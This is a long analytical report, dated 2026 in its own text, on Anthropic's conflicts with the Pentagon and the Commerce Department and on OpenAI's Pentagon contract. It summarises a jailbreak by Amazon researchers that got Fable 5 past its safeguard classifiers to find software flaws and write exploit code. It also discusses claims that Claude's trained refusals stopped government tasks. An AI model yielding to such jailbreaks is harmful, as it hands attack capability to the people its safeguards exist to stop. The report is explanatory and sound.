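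At the May 19 hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas focused more on the model the Pentagon would need next than on the one it already had. AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", he said, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Trump appointed both judges. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice.

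On September 25 Katsas and Rao upheld the exclusion over Henderson's dissent. In the majority opinion, Katsas described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow the company's principles and to refuse certain tasks. He wrote that these limits had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". He also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. The D.C. Circuit majority considered this ample support for finding a risk under § 4713.

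The majority was therefore worried that a model's own constraints could make it shut down, rather than about the remote shutdown that Michael had predicted. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". A model's training can make it refuse an order in the middle of an operation even if nobody at Anthropic can reach it, so Lin's finding that the company had no access to deployed models does not address that concern.

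But the incidents that Katsas cited look like weaker evidence in the California record. The refusals Lin described involved the commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that he had no objection to Claude's use in the overseas operation. Other companies also train their models to refuse some requests, so the risk of an unexpected refusal isn't unique to Claude.

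The majority's reasoning is strongest if Anthropic's refusal to sign is evidence about its future models. A company that would rather lose a large contract than allow certain uses might well train its next model to resist them, and the Pentagon could reasonably consider that when choosing a supplier. It is harder to argue that such a company may "manipulate" a product in the sense of a law about sabotage, and Henderson did not accept that argument. She concluded that the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether it was retaliation, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

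Katsas and Rao did decide that question, and they ruled for the government. They agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but they found no connection between the two. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January and acted only when he refused a term they considered essential. The majority wrote that rhetoric like Hegseth's insults is seldom a sound basis for judging whether an official action is lawful.

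The due process claim failed because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and then let it respond. This reasoning is harder to accept because the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out the contradiction between that plan and the risk designation in its emergency motion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A military at war may need months to replace a risky product, so continued use does not prove there was no risk, but it does suggest that the Pentagon could have waited a few days to hear from the company before excluding it.

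### How both rulings can stand

The courts reviewed different measures under different laws. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was a potential "adversary", while the D.C. Circuit had to decide only whether "any person" might manipulate a product. Section 4713 also expressly allows an agency to postpone notice in urgent cases. Neither court has to follow the other, because appeals from Lin's court in San Francisco go to the Ninth Circuit.

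| Measure | Ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out | Each agency can make its own lawful decision about Claude |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Lin held it unlawful | Contractors may use Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon |
| § 3252 designation | Lin held it unlawful | The Pentagon cannot rely on this statute |
| § 4713 designation | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1 | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it |

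The legal results are compatible, but the two courts gave different accounts of why the government acted, partly because they assigned the burden of proof differently. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, Judge Lin required the government to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion.

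The D.C. Circuit better explains the motive for excluding Anthropic from Pentagon work. Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei publicly refused, and said Anthropic could avoid it by accepting the clause. Lin's account fits the wider measures better, because a disagreement over military contract terms does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude or why a contractor could not buy it for unrelated work.

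A company that refuses a government's terms therefore has some protection, but that protection does not extend to its position as a supplier. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the Pentagon can treat the refusal as evidence of a security risk. Officials who want to avoid a retaliation claim can also learn from Michael's memorandum and omit any mention of the press from their stated reasons.

Contractors may go further than the law requires. After the September ruling, attorneys at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). A large contractor may find it simpler to ban Claude than to prove that no employee used it on a Pentagon project. If many companies do this, Anthropic will lose some of the business that Hegseth's unlawful order would have cost it.

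### The petition for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required. The company also pointed to the conflict with Lin's ruling (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case depends largely on how broadly the court reads the word "manipulate". In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when the statute itself described the threats Congress had in mind.

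Full courts rarely rehear cases, but Anthropic's chances may be better than usual. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch, and expects it to rehear this one, though three cases are a small sample. Anthropic's petition was still pending when he wrote on November 20. If the court grants the petition, it would ordinarily set aside the September judgment while it reconsiders the case.

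### What refusing cost

The Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. It is unclear whether or when the Pentagon formally ended it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. But the government's lawyers later told Lin that agencies had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts, which she attributed to her injunction.

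Anthropic stood to lose much more from its other customers than from the Pentagon agreement. The company estimated in sworn evidence that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the agreement's maximum value.

Some of the damage came quickly. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts, and investors raised similar concerns. Industry groups told the court that their members were losing contracts and did not know which rules applied to products built with Claude.

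The estimate of billions calls for some caution because it came from Anthropic, which was suing, and assumed that all four measures would remain in force. Lin blocked three of them within a month. The government cited reports of Anthropic's growing revenue in the spring as evidence that the company had not suffered, but Lin gave them little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company. The injunction also makes it impossible to tell how accurate the estimate would have been.

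Reuters reported in September that Anthropic estimated the designation had cost it billions in lost business and said its reputation had suffered ahead of a planned stock market listing. In the California case, though, the figure was a forecast of losses if the measures took full effect. The September ruling leaves the company's defense business most exposed.

The Pentagon could replace Claude even while Lin's injunction was in force. On March 5 its chief information officer gave offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, and told them to write the ban into current and future contracts. That period ended on September 1, and that month the Pentagon said it had stopped using the products.

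### What Anthropic's leaders did next

Anthropic's leaders fought the designation in court but kept offering to work with the government. They also had to deal with problems caused by an angry memo Amodei had sent employees on February 27. In it, he dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon agreement as "safety theater" and said that officials disfavored Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. The Information published the memo on March 4, the same day Michael wrote that a deal was close.

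The next day, Amodei apologized for the memo's tone and said in the same statement that Anthropic would challenge the designation in court. He also offered to keep supplying the military at a nominal price, with help from the company's engineers, for as long as the transition required.

The leak may have hurt the last attempt at a settlement, though Hegseth had already signed the designations by then. The government later cited the memo in court as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Lin found nothing to suggest that officials had known about it when they acted.

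Anthropic could have accepted the exclusion quietly and hoped for better relations later. By suing, it kept the two restrictions and won an injunction in 17 days, but it risked prolonging its conflict with a customer that had many ways to hurt it. In April, Anthropic said it had needed to sue to protect itself and its customers but still wanted to work productively with the government (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026)).

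On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program to use its new Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. It had briefed senior officials beforehand, and it later gave government partners access. Amodei and White House officials discussed possible collaboration on April 17. News reports cited in the California case said that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos.

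If the reports about the National Security Agency are right, one part of the Pentagon was using Anthropic's newest model while Pentagon lawyers argued that the department could not trust the company. An agency can reasonably accept a supplier for defensive software work and reject it for combat, where a mistake may kill someone. But Lin noted that the government offered no evidence explaining why it wanted to work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

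## The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's newest models

The Pentagon had earlier demanded that Anthropic loosen its restrictions, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to tighten them by keeping foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials believed that hackers could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic disagreed but complied the same evening, taking both models offline for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

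### The limited release of Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic had already voluntarily withheld an earlier model of the same kind, Mythos Preview, from the public because the model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. It first gave access to 12 American technology and financial firms, including Amazon and Microsoft, through Project Glasswing, its program for repairing important software. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Anthropic then added about 40 American software companies in consultation with security agencies.

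Anthropic's leaders gave up sales of their best model to do this, but they chose the partners and could add more when they thought it was safe. They ran into trouble with the government as the list of partners grew. Foreign companies also wanted access, and the administration approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was nevertheless pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

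### Amazon's report and the calls of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like hacking. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

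Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the matter with White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported.

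Accounts of what happened on June 12 conflict. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) quotes a senior White House official as saying that the administration imposed the controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that there was no begging, and that the company was given 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat.

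Amodei spoke for the company in three calls with Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials. He argued that the jailbreak was narrow and asked for more time and information, but he did not commit to withdrawing the model. Because the company had 90 minutes to answer, asking for more time was much the same as refusing. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", the White House official said. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, later said Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

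Anthropic says it received the first warning of the concern at about 1 p.m. and Lutnick's letter, a binding order, at 5:21 p.m., a little over four hours later.

### The legal authority

Lutnick sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a license for a particular export. Commerce has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This one required Anthropic to get a license before giving any "foreign person" anywhere in the world access to the Mythos or Fable models. Because export controls also apply to foreign nationals inside the United States, the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

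Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers that Lutnick invoked. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick did not explain in the letter why he thought the models posed that risk. Officials described the jailbreak concern to Anthropic orally.

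The legal basis was weak in several places. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no underlying technology or code. Congress was considering a bill to let Commerce control remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought Commerce lacked that power. A rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence also does not easily justify cutting off a British hospital. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

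On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 law, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

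### Why Anthropic shut out everyone

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French engineer working in Boston also counted as a foreign national. Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, so any mistake was a legal risk. By 10 p.m. both models were offline. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models.

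In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it was complying but disagreed that a narrow jailbreak justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied that standard to every company. Anthropic did not mention the board or say who besides Amodei had taken part in the decision.

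### How access returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by June 14, but the first talks ended two days later without an agreement. The company then trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. Glasswing had also used a list of trusted partners, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick could change the new list "at any time". He dropped the license requirement for both models on June 30, in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

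As part of the resolution, Anthropic promised to give officials expanded access to important new models and their safeguards before release, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued work it was already doing. The administration's framework for reviewing models before release is voluntary, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now know Commerce has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes the outcome as a pause in the dispute rather than a lasting settlement.

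### The cost to customers and the share offering

Customers lost the models for 18 days. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported that security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own code, and that more than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order. French politicians said the episode showed the danger of depending on technology that another country can switch off. Some foreign customers may buy elsewhere for that reason, even though access returned.

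The order's effect on revenue is hard to isolate. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45 percent more than in the second, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That was slow growth for Anthropic, but Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to stronger competition and customers' dislike of some Claude models. Nearly all of the shutdown fell in the second quarter, so third-quarter revenue can show only whether customers stayed away afterward.

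The order came at a bad time for Anthropic, which had confidentially submitted a draft filing for its planned share offering on June 1. A recent funding round had valued the company at $965 billion. After the shutdown, the forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares before May 21, 2027, from about 88 to 78 percent. FutureSearch expected regulators to spend longer on the new risk, since the government had shown it could switch off Anthropic's main product at short notice.

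Anthropic still filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the public registration for the offering, on October 26. It told investors that the government might take similar action again and that this could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company also warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on AI safety. The order therefore gave investors a reason to pay less for the shares.

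### A security measure or more pressure

Many observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again. Only Anthropic received an order, and it came three months after the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Sacks had previously called the company "woke". Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that two days after the order, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever" and that every passing day proved the decision right.

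The technical evidence also makes the order look excessive. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report when Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Kessler told Congress that Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for assessing models. According to Anthropic, researchers there agreed that even the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

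But Anthropic was comparing the jailbreak's output with what other models could produce, while officials also had to consider what someone might get out of Fable 5 next. Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without safeguards. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). An administration official said the order did not cover other companies' models because they were less capable than Mythos. That is a coherent reason to single out one company, but it does not explain why the order had to cover every foreigner in the world.

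The roles of the people involved also suggest that a security scare led to the order. The warning came from Amazon, which profits as an investor when Anthropic does well but also sells competing models. Officials had the National Security Agency review the findings. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) quotes a source saying that Bessent, Amazon's contact in the administration, was known as "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth. When Bessent met Amodei in April, both sides had tried to keep the Pentagon dispute out of their other dealings. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order.

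Other companies also faced government pressure that month. Axios reported that OpenAI put a model through government reviews it called unsustainable. Lutnick lifted the order against Anthropic once the company had added a classifier and made its promises. If the administration had wanted to hurt Anthropic, it could have kept the company's main product offline until the share offering.

The order was an unusual export control, but the evidence suggests it was more likely a badly handled response to a real security scare than a continuation of the Pentagon dispute. The dispute may still have made officials less willing to give Amodei the time he asked for. Nobody outside the government can check this, because the public has nothing like the emails and sworn statements that came out in the California case.

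### Why Anthropic obeyed in June

Anthropic could lawfully reject the contract term the Pentagon proposed in February, although it risked losing customers and incurring the threatened penalties. Lutnick's order was binding whether or not Anthropic agreed, and ignoring it could have led to prosecution. Amodei resisted while officials were only asking him to withdraw Fable 5, but the company complied when the letter arrived.

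The order was also easier to accept on principle than the Pentagon's demand. The Pentagon wanted permission for uses that Anthropic opposed, and once Claude was on a classified network, the company could not have seen or stopped them. Commerce wanted Anthropic to stop supplying a model, which it could resume later. Anthropic also said in its June 12 statement that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that this order met none of those conditions.

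Anthropic had far less time to decide in June than it had with the Pentagon. It had discussed the Pentagon's term since the previous fall and exchanged drafts for weeks. It then had three days to answer Hegseth's ultimatum, but its leaders knew their position long before that deadline. On June 12, they had one afternoon to assess a technical report and decide whether to withdraw a product that had been on sale for three days.

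Anthropic could have obeyed the order and challenged it in court, as it had done with the Pentagon's designation. The doubts about Lutnick's authority would have given it a reasonable case. But its first injunction against the government had taken 17 days to win, and this time it got both models back by negotiating for 18 days.

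## OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

Late on February 27, 2026, hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, OpenAI announced that its models would run on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI had accepted the term that Anthropic refused, which let the Pentagon use the models for any lawful purpose. Its leaders said they had kept Anthropic's two restrictions and added a third. To enforce these restrictions, OpenAI relied less on the contract than Anthropic had and more on technology it would run itself.

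### The end of OpenAI's military ban

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 10, 2024. The Intercept (2024) reported that the company had quietly deleted the phrase. A spokesperson told Verdict that OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open source software, and that it had been unclear whether the old policy allowed such work. OpenAI kept a ban on using its products to "develop or use weapons".

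OpenAI could have solved the problem the spokesperson described by making an exception for defensive software, so deleting the ban went much further than necessary. But the ban had not stopped the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2023, according to a Wired report cited by TechRadar.

In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes "in both warfighting and enterprise domains" and promised $2 million of it immediately (Kundu, *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*). On February 9, 2026, the company announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* that it was joining the Pentagon's internal platform. It had stayed off classified networks, and later said this was because its safeguards were not ready.

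### Four days in February

Hegseth gave Anthropic its ultimatum on February 24. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contacted Emil Michael the next day, and within 24 hours they had a framework in which OpenAI accepted "all lawful use". The New York Times reported this timeline, which The Decoder summarized in *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*.

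On the evening of February 26, Altman told employees in a memo that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic. He said he would ask for a contract covering any use "except those which are unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", and gave domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons as examples, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). But Anthropic wanted to prohibit two uses even where they were legal, while Altman's wording excluded them only if they were unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments.

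The next morning, Altman told CNBC that he mostly trusted Anthropic and that the Pentagon should not be threatening companies with the Defense Production Act, according to OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). If the Times is right, he had the outline of a deal by then. He had been open with staff about wanting one, and said in the memo that he hoped to "help de-escalate things".

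That afternoon Altman told a staff meeting that an agreement was taking shape, and he announced the deal a few hours later. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that OpenAI's leaders had worried most about foreign surveillance, and about AI surveillance threatening democracy. They also accepted the argument that national security officers "can't do their jobs" without spying abroad, and the limits OpenAI later published do not restrict such spying.

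### The published contract terms

OpenAI released a few paragraphs of the contract the next day, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The excerpt's first sentence lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The limit to lawful purposes adds no new prohibition, though OpenAI says a violation would also let it end the contract. The Pentagon decides what its operations require, and the excerpt does not specify whose protocols apply.

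The contract bars the Pentagon from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the limit depends on rules outside the contract. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgment but does not require a person to approve each attack. If the Pentagon's reviewers approved a drone that chose its own targets, this clause would probably allow the system to direct it. Similarly, the contract reserves other high-stakes decisions for humans only where existing rules already do. OpenAI's public red line is much broader, ruling out any use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems".

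The contract also requires the Pentagon to test any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems under realistic conditions, as the directive does. That should keep untested software out of weapons, but the Pentagon does the testing and judges the results.

In intelligence work, the Pentagon must handle private information according to the Fourth Amendment, two federal laws, a presidential order on intelligence gathering and the Pentagon's own directives. It may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. An agency could argue that any internal rule makes monitoring constrained, and that records sold by data brokers are not private.

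The last clause allows domestic law enforcement only where the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit it. The 1878 act generally bars the military from acting as police, but Congress has made exceptions, including the Insurrection Act.

OpenAI said that the contract would hold the Pentagon to these laws and policies as they stood at signing. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, argued that naming them "protects against changes in law or policy that we can't anticipate" (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). The wording only partly supports her. The testing requirement cites the directive's January 2023 version, but the clause on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote on X that the Pentagon can change its policies whenever it wants and that the published text did not commit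 it to the current ones forever, though he thought the contract did seem to bind it to existing interpretations of surveillance law. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* was more skeptical, arguing that contract law does not usually fix the meaning of "lawful" at signing. The question became more pressing in June, when President Trump's memorandum on military AI ordered an update of the directive.

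### Cloud hosting, filters and engineers

OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud. It promised not to install them on "edge devices", meaning computers inside equipment such as aircraft and drones, and says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on one. This argument is good when a weapon cannot depend on a connection, but weaker when the weapon can receive targets from a data center. Cloud hosting does not prevent mass surveillance, because agencies can analyze the data in a data center.

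OpenAI also runs what it calls a safety stack, a set of controls between the users and the model. It includes classifiers that check prompts and block those that appear to cross a red line. OpenAI may train the models to resist such requests as well. The company says it has "full discretion" over these controls and can update them. Altman told employees that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply.

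The safety stack is the only part of the agreement that can stop a use as it happens. It could also block a lawful use, and the published clauses do not establish whose decision would stand if the Pentagon objected. The answer may be in a section titled "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it before giving the contract papers to reporters, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The papers The Intercept received on Google and xAI contain no such section, though the publication was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements.

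It is surprising that the Pentagon accepted these filters. Hegseth had told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto, and OpenAI's filters are closer to a veto than anything in Anthropic's contract. Officials may have found automatic refusals easier to accept than an executive who might ask questions about a raid. They may also have expected to negotiate for fewer refusals.

OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the military, and safety researchers with clearances monitor how the military uses the system. A contract amendment dated February 27 allows the engineers to go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, which run military operations in a region or field. The engineers might notice misuse that a filter misses, but their main job under the amendment is to help the government set up and use the system. The published terms don't give them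 the power to halt an operation or specify whom they should alert.

### The March changes on surveillance

The terms drew heavy criticism over the weekend, much of it about commercial data. Mulligan conceded on X that OpenAI "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets". Altman went back to Michael, and on March 2 OpenAI published additional language. The changes had not been formally signed when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the agreement to make them.

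| | Original wording | Added on March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the Pentagon may not do | "unconstrained monitoring" | intentional "domestic surveillance", including "deliberate tracking" |
| Data named | "private information" | "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
| People protected | US persons | US persons and nationals |
| Defense intelligence agencies | Must follow existing law | May not use the service without a further agreement |

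The reference to commercial data was the most important change. Buying and analyzing such data is largely legal for agencies, so the amended contract prohibits something that "any lawful use" would otherwise permit. The new clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer might read as limiting the ban to illegal surveillance. That reading is hard to reconcile with the next sentence, in which the Pentagon says it understands the ban to cover purchased data.

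The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a larger gap. If an analyst searches purchased phone records for a foreign agent and the model also assembles profiles of hundreds of Americans, the Pentagon could say that nobody intended to monitor them. Anthropic had warned the Pentagon about this problem. The clause also leaves out many foreigners living in the United States, because "US persons" generally means citizens, permanent residents and American organizations.

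Excluding intelligence agencies is useful because they are the most likely to do this kind of analysis. Mulligan named the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had bought phone location data. But the two sides can end the exclusion by agreeing to change the contract. OpenAI said the Pentagon had "affirmed" the exclusion, but did not include it in the contract language it quoted.

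Bullock called the new wording "a significant improvement" on surveillance but said it did not address autonomous weapons, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). A Pentagon official told Axios that the change proved the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place." If Amodei's account is accurate, however, the Pentagon had just asked Anthropic to delete a provision on bulk data. OpenAI then obtained a similar protection within three days, perhaps because it had accepted lawful use as the general rule, or because officials got on better with Altman than with Amodei.

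### How Altman defended the decision

Altman answered questions on X the night after the deal. He admitted that it "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good", but said he had hurried to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry. He worried that the government might nationalize an AI company or force one to supply its technology. He said OpenAI would "look like geniuses" if the deal led to a truce. He opposed the threatened designation of Anthropic and asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms.

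By that test, rushing the deal did not work. Hegseth signed the formal designations of Anthropic on March 3. The day before, Altman had written to employees that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

Altman also made a separate argument based on democracy. He was surprised that so many critics trusted technology executives more than officials who answer to Congress and voters. He did not want AI companies to "act like they have more power than the government" and found that prospect terrifying. He added that he would also be terrified if the government decided that mass domestic surveillance was acceptable.

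Altman was blunter at a staff meeting on March 3. He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he told employees, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. He added that they might approve of the strike on Iran and object to the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that" (The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*).

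Most suppliers would accept that division of labor. But Altman also suggested that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon arose partly because Anthropic wanted a say in operations. Judge Lin's later findings do not support this.

### Dissent and review inside OpenAI

Many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic before the deal, and some criticized their company afterward. Leo Gao, who works on aligning AI models with human values, wrote that OpenAI had agreed to allow use for all lawful purposes and added "window dressing". Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, did not think the deal "was worth it". Some employees wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract and report to staff.

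The amendments satisfied some critics. Noam Brown, a researcher, said the first version had left legitimate questions about new forms of legal surveillance unanswered, and he supported the revision. But he thought the public should not have to trust AI companies or intelligence agencies, and he wanted democratic institutions to close the remaining gaps before the agencies got access.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics and consumer hardware at OpenAI, resigned on March 7. She believed AI had an important role in national security, but wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got" (Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026)). She said she was leaving on "principle", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon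 AI deal* (2026), and expressed deep respect for Altman. Her complaint about deliberation is hard to dismiss, since Altman conceded that the deal was rushed and OpenAI had to revise the surveillance terms within days.

It is unclear who besides Altman approved the agreement. In his February 26 memo, he told employees he would meet "with our safety teams before we decide what to do". Mulligan and Sasha Baker, the head of national security policy, spoke at a staff meeting the next day. Neither the memo nor OpenAI's published explanation mentions a review by the board or its safety committee. Directors could have reviewed the agreement privately, but they would have had only a day or two between the framework and the announcement.

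Paul Nakasone led US Cyber Command before he joined OpenAI's board. Poulson has raised a possible conflict of interest over OpenAI's $3.5 million contract with the command.

### The case for filters and a seat at the table

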